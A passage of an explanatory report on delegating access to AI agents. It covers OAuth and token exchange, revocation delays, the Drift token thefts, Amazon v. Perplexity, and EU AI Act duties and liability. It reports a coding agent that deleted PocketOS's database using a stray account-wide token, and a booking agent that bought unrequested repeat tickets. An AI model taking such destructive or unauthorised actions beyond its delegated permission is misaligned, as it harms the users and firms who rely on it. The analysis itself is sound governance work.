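4. The calendar company sends the browser back with a one-time code, which the program exchanges for an access token. The program often gets a refresh token too, which it can use to obtain new access tokens.
5. The program sends the access token with every request. The calendar company's server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the requested action.
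6. When the access token expires, the program uses the refresh token to get another. The user doesn't have to do anything, and the cycle continues until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it.

The user can end the agent's access to the calendar in the calendar account's settings. The calendar company can end it for one user or for everyone. The agent's maker can replace the secret keys that its program uses to identify itself, which may cut off all its customers at once.

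The approval in the third step suits an ordinary app better than an agent. According to *AI Identity*, OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that access passes only once, from the user to one program. A calendar app does the same few things every day, so the user knows roughly what the approval covers. An agent chooses its actions after the approval, and permission to edit events lets it delete a year of meetings as well as move one. The identifier from the first step also belongs to the maker's program, so the calendar company may not be able to tell apart several agents that run on it.

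*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes building on these standards. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, already issues an ID token with information about the person who logged in. South and colleagues would extend it to identify agents as well, and add tokens that carry the user's delegated authority. For people with several agents, they suggest a central server where the user sets a rule once for every agent. A user could then forbid purchases above a certain amount without finding the setting in each product.

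### When one agent passes access to another

Suppose the scheduling agent asks another company's agent to find an hour when four people are free. The second agent needs to read the calendar but not change it.

If the scheduling agent forwards its own token, the second agent can edit events too, and the calendar company's logs will list both agents' actions under the scheduling agent's name. Token exchange is safer. The scheduling agent presents its token to the server that issues tokens and requests a new one for the second agent. The new token can name both agents and the user, permit only reading, and expire after ten minutes. *AI Identity* describes the on-behalf-of flow, a version of this method from the OpenID Foundation, the body behind OpenID Connect.

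*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the OpenID Connect standard, sets rules for delegation chains. No agent may pass on more permission than it has, and each delegator must explicitly authorise the next step. The system that receives a request must check the whole chain, not just the last token. The proposal also recommends time limits and lets an organisation cap the length of the chain.

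Revoking an agent's access also has to revoke any access it passed on to other agents. If the user cancels the scheduling agent's access, the second agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the calendar company checks whether the scheduling agent's permission is still valid.

Long chains also make mistakes harder to trace. Jenkins and colleagues warn that one instruction can set off many dependent actions, which become harder to attribute at each step. Detailed logs help, but they can amount to surveillance of the people whose accounts the agents use. A medical agent's logs, for example, may contain intimate information about patients.

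Companies do not yet share a standard format for recording who delegated what to whom. *AI Identity* reports that a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) project on software and AI identity identified this gap as an obstacle to business adoption. A firm can enforce the rules among its own agents, but it can't assume that an outside service can interpret a chain of delegations.

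### A formal definition

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, define delegation precisely enough for a computer to check. Their system is decentralised, meaning that no single company issues identities or keeps the records. Each delegation has an owner, an agent, a permission, and a start and end time. In their example, Alice lets a trading bot called AgentX trade up to $50,000 between two times:

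(Alice, AgentX, trade up to $50,000, t₁, t₂)

AgentX may take an action at time *t* only if all of the following are true:

- The records list Alice as the owner of AgentX.
- Alice has delegated permission for that action to AgentX.
- *t* is no earlier than t₁ and no later than t₂.
- Alice has not revoked the delegation.

The owner here is responsible for the agent and also grants its permissions, whereas Dias Ferreira's scheme separates these roles. The formula also doesn't cover an agent that delegates to another agent, so Alice would have to authorise the second agent herself.

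The $50,000 limit applies to each trade. Ramil and colleagues elsewhere call it a maximum trade size, and the formula checks each action separately, so AgentX could make ten trades of $50,000 each. An owner who wants to cap total spending has to write that cap into the permission, and a program has to keep a running total.

Ramil and colleagues also consider what happens when Alice revokes the permission while a trade is pending. They propose a waiting period for trades above $10,000. Their example uses a blockchain, a shared ledger that adds a block of records every 12 seconds. AgentX submits a $50,000 trade, which must wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes. Alice revokes the permission one minute later. Her revocation becomes final about four minutes after that, well before the trade can go ahead, so the system rejects the trade.

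But Alice has less than the full 13 minutes to react, because her revocation needs about 20 blocks to become final. She has to submit it within the first 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes. In the formal proof, any revocation submitted during the waiting period is early enough, but in the example, one submitted after 50 blocks might be too late. AgentX could also avoid the wait by making five trades of $10,000.

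Ramil and colleagues describe the scheme but report no trial of it. They acknowledge that it can prove which owner authorised an agent but can make that owner pay only from money locked up in advance. An owner can also use a pseudonym, so investigators may still have to find out who the owner is.

### How long a cancelled token keeps working

Cancelling an agent's access does not always stop the agent at once. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time themselves, without asking the issuer whether someone has revoked it. A token the agent already has then keeps working until it expires.

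Suppose an agent gets a 60-minute token at 12:00, and its owner cancels renewal at 12:10. The agent can't get another token, but the current one works until 13:00. At 20 calls a minute, the agent can make 50 × 20 = 1,000 more calls. With 5-minute tokens, it could make at most 5 × 20 = 100 more calls, even if the owner canceled just after a renewal.

In general, the number of remaining calls is the call rate multiplied by the time left on the token. The table shows the worst case for each arrangement, in which the owner cancels right after the agent receives a new token or the service completes a check.

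| Arrangement | Most calls after cancellation | Routine cost per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, no central check | 1,200 | 1 renewal an hour |
| 5-minute token, no central check | 100 | 12 renewals an hour |
| Central check, with the answer reused for 30 seconds | 10 | Up to 120 checks an hour |
| Central check on every call | None, apart from calls already accepted | 1,200 checks an hour |

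A company with a thousand agents would have to handle 12,000 renewals an hour with 5-minute tokens, which most systems can manage. The bigger problem is that the agents depend on the server that issues the tokens. If it fails for ten minutes, every agent with 5-minute tokens stops working, while most agents with 60-minute tokens carry on.

Central checks increase that dependence because a failure can interrupt work immediately. They also delay each call and let the issuer see when and where an agent is active. A service could accept tokens without checking them whenever the issuer is unreachable, but an attacker who can block the connection could then keep using a revoked token.

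As a compromise, Ramil and colleagues suggest that a service store the result of a check for a short time and that the revocation registry notify the service of any cancellation. Services could also reserve central checks for actions that are hard to undo, such as bank transfers, because a single transfer made after cancellation is a bigger problem than a thousand calendar entries read after it.

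These figures count only the time after someone cancels access. If nobody notices a problem for a week, an agent or a thief with a valid refresh token can renew even 5-minute tokens all week.

### The Drift token thefts

In August 2025, thieves used tokens that hundreds of companies had issued to Drift, an AI chat agent made by Salesloft. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records.

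According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens for customers' connections. The intruder could then use those tokens without going through Drift, and none of this involved an error by the agent.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the thefts, reports that the intruder exported large amounts of data from Salesforce from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesforce's core platform accepted the tokens because they were valid, not because it had a flaw. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure is an upper estimate based on what Google knew, not a count of confirmed thefts.

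On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, twelve days after the first known theft. Salesforce also removed Drift from its marketplace.

In its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate their old tokens. As Krebs on Security (2025) points out, Salesloft didn't mention that someone had already stolen those tokens. A customer could easily have taken the notice for routine maintenance and not checked for missing data. The Record reports that Salesforce and Salesloft notified the internet company Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the last theft of its data. Workday, which makes business software, also learned of the problem that day, then disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens itself.

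The first revocation covered only Salesforce. On 9 August, the intruder had also used Drift Email tokens to read mail in what Google called a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
| From 23 August | Workday | Its own connections to Drift |
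| By 28 August | Google | Drift Email's tokens, and the link between Drift and Google Workspace |
| 5 September | Salesloft | Drift itself, until 16 September |
| No common date | Customers that used API keys | Each key, in the other service's settings |

The last row shows a practical difference between tokens and keys. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the credentials that identified its program. It couldn't do this for API keys, so customers who had used them to connect Drift to other services had to find and revoke them in those services. Salesloft was still urging them to do so when it announced the shutdown in September.

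Larsen and colleagues found that the intruder searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services, and they believe this was the main purpose of the thefts. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the data stolen from it and replaced them all, although it saw no suspicious use of them. An organisation that loses one token may therefore have to revoke many others, including some that it never gave to the agent.

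Shorter-lived access tokens would have made little difference to a thief who also had the refresh tokens. Limiting the internet addresses from which the tokens could be used might have helped more. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of addresses, so they should treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. A service that enforced this list could have refused the intruder's requests even though the tokens were valid.

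Revoking access also didn't delete the data that programs had already copied. When Salesforce temporarily disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, Salesloft told customers that its AI agents would keep working with the records they had last received. Someone who cancels an agent's access for privacy reasons therefore also needs to ask its operator to delete its copies.

### The PocketOS token

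The thefts from Drift's customers went on for at least ten days, but the coding agent at PocketOS deleted the firm's database in nine seconds. Neither a token that expired after five minutes nor a central check would have stopped the deletion, because the token was valid and nobody yet had a reason to revoke it.

A token with narrower permissions could have prevented the deletion. The token covered PocketOS's whole account with its cloud host, Railway. A token limited to a single project would have protected everything outside that project. To protect the database as well, PocketOS would have had to keep any token for the database's project off the machine, or use one that could not delete data.

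Under Ramil and colleagues' definition, nobody had delegated to this agent the permission to delete the database. Railway's system couldn't require such delegation, because the token identified the account and not the program using it. If Railway had required a token in the agent's own name, the stray token on the user's machine would not have been enough to delete the database.

Before connecting an agent, its owner can search the computer for credentials the agent could find, then move or cancel them. The chain of custody should include these credentials as well as the ones the owner lent on purpose. For each one, it helps to record the account, the scope, the expiry date, where to revoke it, and which other programs would stop working if it were revoked.

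### The site's permission

A user can lend an agent access to a shopping account, but the shop may not want agents using it. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are fighting over this in court. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that it did not allow this. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself to websites, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so.

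Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 the trial court ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that the Assistant probably entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". An appeals court suspended that order while Perplexity appealed.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that, on the evidence so far, it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. Comet runs on the user's own computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers never contact Amazon directly. Smith added that Amazon's reading of the law could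 expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

Amazon had relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held a company called Power Ventures liable for sending messages through Facebook, with users' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. Smith replied that the court in that case had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers, and had focused on whether it had authorisation.

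The reasoning depends on how the agent works. Many agents run on their maker's servers and log in from there, so the maker's computers do contact the site. Smith left open whether Perplexity would count as accessing Amazon if new evidence showed it had more control over the Assistant. A company that runs its agent in the cloud therefore cannot safely assume the decision protects it.

The court also declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. So the user's permission helped Perplexity against a hacking claim but did not oblige Amazon to serve the agent.

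Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with data from its own servers. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the assistant. Muse's users saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to.

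Amazon's objections to Muse again concern the difference between a shared key and a named delegation. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta said at Muse's launch that the assistant uses passwords from secure storage without being able to see them. That may keep the model from leaking a password, but it doesn't help Amazon tell whether the customer or the agent is shopping.

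Amazon argues that agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. A shop also has practical reasons to know when an agent is buying, such as investigating a disputed order. But Amazon sells its own AI agents, and a shop that can identify outside agents can also exclude them to protect its business. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and thought an order against Perplexity would reduce consumer choice.

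This gives agents' makers a reason to avoid the named delegation that would make their agents accountable, because sites can easily block an agent that identifies itself but may not notice one that uses the customer's login. Sites could change that incentive by offering agents separate, limited access instead of banning them. Until they do, a customer should read a site's terms before lending an agent a login, because the customer agreed to those terms and the site can suspend the customer's account.

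## Which regulatory duties move with the agent

A website's terms bind the customers who accept them, but regulation can give a company duties it never agreed to. Some of these duties pass to another company along with an agent. The EU's AI Act divides such duties in the most detail. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, so American and Chinese developers can have duties under it.

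### Providers and deployers

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent usually contains a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, and that the agent as a whole usually counts as an AI system. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act therefore regulates the model and the agent separately, and that the two may have different providers.

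Under the Act, a company that develops a general-purpose model and offers it on the EU market is a model provider. A company that sells an agent or puts one into service under its own name is a system provider, even if it paid someone else to build the agent. A company that uses an agent in its work is a deployer. OpenAI's white paper used "deployer" for the firm that builds and operates an agent, but under the Act that firm is usually the system provider, and its business customers are the deployers. People who use an agent for purely private purposes have none of these roles, so user E would have no duties under the Act if the trip to Lisbon was a holiday.

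| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Document the model, give agent builders the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, must also assess and reduce that risk. |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, document and test the system, write its instructions, build in human oversight, assess it against the Act before release and correct faults afterwards |
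| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and suspend use if it appears to present a risk |

Most duties for systems apply only to high-risk ones. An agent is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as some medical devices, or if its provider intends it for a sensitive area. These areas include employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A provider can still document why an agent in one of these areas poses no significant risk. That might work for an agent that only books interview times, but not for one that ranks applicants.

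Nannini and colleagues classify recruitment agents as high-risk. They list mainly transparency duties for coding agents, and the same for customer service agents unless these feed into decisions on credit or insurance. On that reading, neither the agent that deleted PocketOS's database nor a travel-booking agent is high-risk, so the legal requirement for a built-in stop would not cover them even once it takes effect.

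### What applies now

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Model providers' duties | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026; models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
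| Transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties in sensitive areas such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The postponed rules include Article 14 on the stop button, Article 25 on changes of provider and Article 26 on deployers. A firm that rebrands a recruitment agent in December 2026 therefore doesn't yet take on a high-risk provider's duties. But EU data protection law already restricts automated decisions about applicants.

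Some agents will be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. A provider that lawfully put one unit of an agent on the market before the start date can keep selling units of the same type and model until it significantly changes the design. Agents intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may not last long for an agent whose provider regularly replaces the underlying AI model, if regulators treat that as a significant change. The Omnibus also leaves open whether an unchanged agent sold under a new brand is still the same type and model.

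### How another firm becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a distributor, deployer or other outsider can become the provider of an agent that is already on the market or in service. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. An outsider becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk agent.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk agent, which remains high-risk.
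- It changes the intended purpose of an agent so that the agent becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. This definition is hard to apply to agents because they can change without anyone editing them. An agent that remembers recruiters' past choices, for example, may rank applicants differently after six months. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a think-tank report from June 2026, notes that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the chain.

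The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must still cooperate closely with the new provider. Since the July amendment, this duty has explicitly included supplying adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The Act also protects trade secrets, so the two companies may disagree about how much the original provider has to reveal.

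The original provider does not have to cooperate if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This exemption protects a company when a customer turns its general office agent into a recruitment tool, but it seems unlikely to protect the seller of an agent that was high-risk from the start.

When a firm rebrands a high-risk agent, a contract can change who holds the provider's duties. Article 25 leaves unclear whether regulators must accept that change or whether it only settles claims between the firm and the original provider. The firm should therefore be ready to answer to regulators directly.

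These changes affect only the agent. The company that provides the general-purpose model keeps its own duties whoever becomes the agent's provider.

### A recruitment agent under a new name

Suppose that in 2028 a software vendor launches a recruitment agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants and sends rejection emails. The vendor built it on another company's model and runs the agent on its own servers. A staffing agency puts its own name on the agent and sells access to employers, including a retailer.

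Before the rebranding, the vendor is the system provider. Afterwards, the agency is the system provider of the rebranded agent, and the retailer is a deployer. The vendor remains the provider of the same agent wherever it is sold under the vendor's name. The model's developer remains the model provider throughout.

The agency now has to show that the agent meets the high-risk requirements, although it wrote none of the software. For recruitment agents, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so an outside body may not catch what the agency misses. The agency should get the documentation, the list of known failures and access for testing before it starts selling, because the vendor has less reason to hurry once it has been paid.

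Slightly different facts change the result:

| What the agency does | Who is the system provider | What the vendor owes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the agent as sold, under the vendor's name | Vendor | All of a provider's duties |
| Sells the agent under its own name | Agency, subject to any contract | Cooperation |
| Adds scoring of video interviews that the vendor's assessment did not cover | Agency, if the change is substantial | Cooperation |
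| Uses a general office agent to rank applicants | Agency | Cooperation, or nothing if the vendor clearly ruled out high-risk uses |

Article 25 may also cover an employer that buys the agent for its own use and puts its logo on the page applicants see, because the article applies to anyone who puts their name on a high-risk system and doesn't mention resale. The employer should ask the vendor to keep its own name on the product, or settle in the contract who holds the regulatory duties.

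### The stop button and the duty to suspend

The provider of a high-risk system must build in a way to stop it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The provider also describes this control in the instructions, and the deployer's staff use it.

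The Act doesn't define a safe state, and Tech Policy Press's *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* objects that an agent may have no clear one to return to. A provider can still define one for a particular agent, which would give staff something definite to check. For the recruitment agent, it might mean that no rejection emails are waiting to go out, that a person will review every application the agent rejected that week, and that someone has saved the logs.

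The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives deployers their own duty. If a deployer has reason to think that the agent may present a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

Perez points out that the provider writes those instructions and that the Act gives deployers no independent way to find the risks. In the recruitment case, suppose the agent starts rejecting everyone with a gap in their work history. A retailer with forty applicants may not notice, or may attribute it to chance. The agency could see the pattern across two hundred employers, but only if it collects their results.

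If the retailer does notice, the Act sets off a series of notices:

1. The retailer suspends its own use and informs the agency and the authority. Other employers' copies of the service keep running.
2. The agency takes corrective action, which may mean disabling or withdrawing the agent. It informs its distributors and the other employers.
3. If the fault amounts to a serious incident, for example because it breaches anti-discrimination law, the agency reports it to the authority. The normal limit is fifteen days, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases.
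4. The other employers suspend their own use if they now have reason to see a risk.

These steps don't expressly require anyone to tell the vendor, whose servers are running the agent. The agency would presumably call the vendor anyway, because it needs the vendor's help to fix the fault. But Perez is right that the Act sets the order in which companies inform each other, but not the order in which they act. It also doesn't require anyone to confirm that the agent has stopped.

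Article 25(4) partly fills the gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The provider's duties include providing a stop control and correcting faults, so the agreement has to give the agency whatever it needs from the vendor to do both. Perez reads the provision as not covering what these companies owe each other when the system must be stopped, but that is true only of how they coordinate.

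The agency and the vendor can add the rest in their contract, including who answers the telephone at weekends, how quickly the vendor must halt the agent, how it confirms the halt and who may restart it. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that fails to make the written agreement, or an original provider that refuses to cooperate, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower).

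### Whether the duty moves to the wrong party

Perez argues that Article 25 can shift the duty to act onto a company that is less able to stop the system. The recruitment case fits this objection because the agency must correct or disable an agent that the vendor runs.

Perez also lists several limits on the transfer, but most do little to answer the objection. A contract can allocate the duties differently, but the Act provides for this only for rebranding, and the companies have to think of it beforehand. Only a provider's duties for high-risk systems move, but these include building in a stop and correcting faults, which matter most here. If the original provider ruled out high-risk uses, the new provider is worse off, because it gets the duties without the original provider's help.

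The model provider's continuing duties concern the model in general, and they don't oblige the provider to halt one agency's recruitment agent either. Public authorities have separate powers to have systems and models withdrawn.

The July 2026 amendment helps more because it covers failure modes and access for testing. The earlier wording, which Perez quotes, mentioned neither. An agency that knows how the agent tends to fail can decide sooner that the agent must stop. But access for testing does not give the agency the power to shut down the vendor's server.

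The strength of the objection depends on who runs the agent after the handoff. If the agency had installed it on its own servers, the ability to stop the agent would have moved along with the duty, and leaving the duty with the vendor would have made a company responsible for an agent it could not stop. Even when the vendor hosts the agent, the agency can close employers' accounts or cancel the credential that lets the agent send email.

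There is also good reason to hold the rebranding firm responsible, because it chose the customers and they may know of no other company to complain to. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that disclosure by providers is enough when responsibility is divided among many companies. The recruitment case supports them, because the agency needs a contractual right to order the vendor to stop the agent, as well as information about it.

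### When a modifier becomes a model provider

The agency might also train the underlying model further. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't specify when further training makes the agency a model provider. The European Commission therefore set a test in its July 2025 guidelines. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says they will guide its enforcement.

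Take a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate of the computing needed is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (100 billion) × (15 trillion) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

The threshold is a third of this, or 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the agency trains the model on another billion tokens of CVs and job advertisements, it uses 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. It would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a model provider.

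If a modifier does not know how much computing the original model took, the guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025) instead use a fixed figure, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Even above the threshold, the modifier's duties cover only the modification, according to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. One such duty is to add details of the new training data to the original documentation. The original provider remains responsible for its own model.

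The test is easy to apply when the figures are available, and it spares thousands of small firms from documenting models they have barely changed. But it measures the computing used to change a model, not the effect of the change. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original computing, so the people who uploaded such models to Hugging Face would rarely become model providers. Under the rules for agents, by contrast, a change to a high-risk agent can make a firm its provider if it affects the agent's compliance, however little computing it took.

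### What open-source licences exempt

The AI Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the amendments marked, this exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices or systems with transparency duties. A free and open-source recruitment agent therefore has to meet the same high-risk requirements as a paid one.

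Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation for authorities or the information for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model with published weights qualifies only if its licence lets people use, modify and distribute it freely. A licence that requires a separate commercial agreement for certain uses doesn't meet this condition. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably wouldn't meet it, because large companies that sell access to models need such an agreement.

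Article 25(4) separately exempts companies that publish open-source tools and components from needing a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system that uses them, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. A firm that downloads an open-weight model for its recruitment agent may therefore need an agreement with a developer it has never contacted. Article 25 doesn't specify whether a published licence and documentation would be enough.

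### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez. In January, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework specifically for agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and access to tools before deployment, make named people accountable, decide which actions need human approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do.

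Because the framework isn't limited to high-risk systems, its advice also applies to coding and booking agents that the AI Act regulates only lightly. But a Singaporean firm that rebrands an agent takes on no new legal duties under the framework, so the parties have to agree by contract who oversees the agent and who stops it.

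## Who answers when a handed-off agent causes harm

A company can meet all its regulatory duties and still have to compensate someone its agent has harmed, because liability law separately determines who pays for harm. Courts have decided few cases about agents that passed through several companies, so lawyers mostly reason from older rules about human representatives, carelessness and defective goods.

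A court could work through four questions:

1. Who authorised the act? That person or company usually has to honour it, for example by paying for a purchase.
2. Who was careless? Anyone who failed to take reasonable care may owe compensation for the harm that followed.
3. Was the product defective? If so, its manufacturer may have to pay even if it took care.
4. What do the contracts say? They can move the loss from one signatory to another.

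An injured person can bring several of these claims at once, against several parties. The contracts come last because they affect only what the companies owe each other.

### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as a purchasing manager who orders goods for a company. The company is the principal and the manager is its representative. (Lawyers say "agent", which is confusing here.)

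A representative has actual authority to do whatever the principal's words or conduct reasonably lead the representative to think is allowed. Apparent authority depends instead on what the principal leads an outsider to believe. If a company privately tells its purchasing manager to spend no more than €1,000 on any order, a supplier who reasonably relies on the manager's job title can still enforce an order for €5,000. The company may then claim the loss from the manager.

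The travel-booking agent that kept buying tickets to Lisbon raises the same issue. User E asked for one return flight, so the second ticket was outside the agent's actual authority. But the airline saw a valid card and the right name, and had no reason to doubt the order. By the tenth identical ticket for the same passenger, the airline would find it harder to argue that it reasonably believed E wanted them all. In nearly every US state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also lets software form a binding contract without a person reviewing its actions. E might therefore owe the airline for at least one unwanted ticket, and would have to recover the money from the agent's maker.

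### Where agency law fits software badly

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the standard American definition of agency from a 2006 restatement of the law. Under that definition, one person must agree to act for another and under the other's control. Software cannot agree to anything, so it does not meet the definition. The same restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as the failure of any other tool.

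Agency law also relies on remedies that don't work on a program. The company in the example could sue or dismiss its purchasing manager, which gives her a reason to stay within her limit. An AI agent has no money to lose. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

Employers usually have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, and some scholars would apply that rule to AI agents. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this approach has a gap, because an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. The article therefore considers giving agents legal duties of their own.

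It can also be unclear what an instruction authorised. Kolt describes a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said whether the agent may hire other agents, or how often it must ask for consent. A human representative would fill these gaps guided by common sense and some fear of the consequences.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, and conclude that courts shouldn't apply it directly to software. An online service's API can enforce a limit on an agent's authority by rejecting any order above it, which is more dependable than penalising the agent afterwards. They also find that current training methods neglect loyalty, a central duty of human representatives. The ClawHub skill that recommended financial products to earn its publisher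 a commission shows why loyalty matters.

Their approach works only if someone has set the right limits. At PocketOS, the cloud company's API accepted the agent's deletion command because the token allowed it. Who has to answer for the missing limit usually depends on who was careless.

### Who was careless

To win a negligence claim, an injured person generally must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law recognises. A bad result alone does not prove negligence. Herbosch (2025) observes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI decisions, like human ones, are inherently imperfect, so some harm is inevitable as more people use agents.

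In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. Omitting a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a firm's agent can delete customer records, and there is a 1% chance each year that it wrongly deletes records worth €500,000. The expected loss is 1% × €500,000 = €5,000 a year. If it costs €2,000 a year to have a person confirm each deletion, and this would prevent every mistake, the firm is careless to omit it. But if the person would catch only a third of the mistakes, the benefit falls to about €1,700, and another precaution, such as a recoverable backup, may make more sense. Courts seldom have such exact figures, but they often make a similar comparison.

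Carelessness by several parties can contribute to the same accident. The developer may have tested the model poorly, the vendor may have failed to warn customers about a known weakness, and the deployer may have given the agent more permissions than its task required. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects vendors to face claims that they did not warn deployers about agents accessing other companies' systems. It also thinks negligence could become the main basis for claims over agents, because courts can adapt it to the facts of each case. If a company ignored its duties under the AI Act, a claimant may use that as evidence of fault.

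Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who thinks US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without fault if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That is difficult because there are still few settled standards for what a careful developer does, and developers hold most of the evidence.

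### "The AI did it"

A company might argue that its software acted on its own. Air Canada made a similar argument in a dispute with Jake Moffatt, who had asked the chatbot on its website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. But it also linked to a page that said the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

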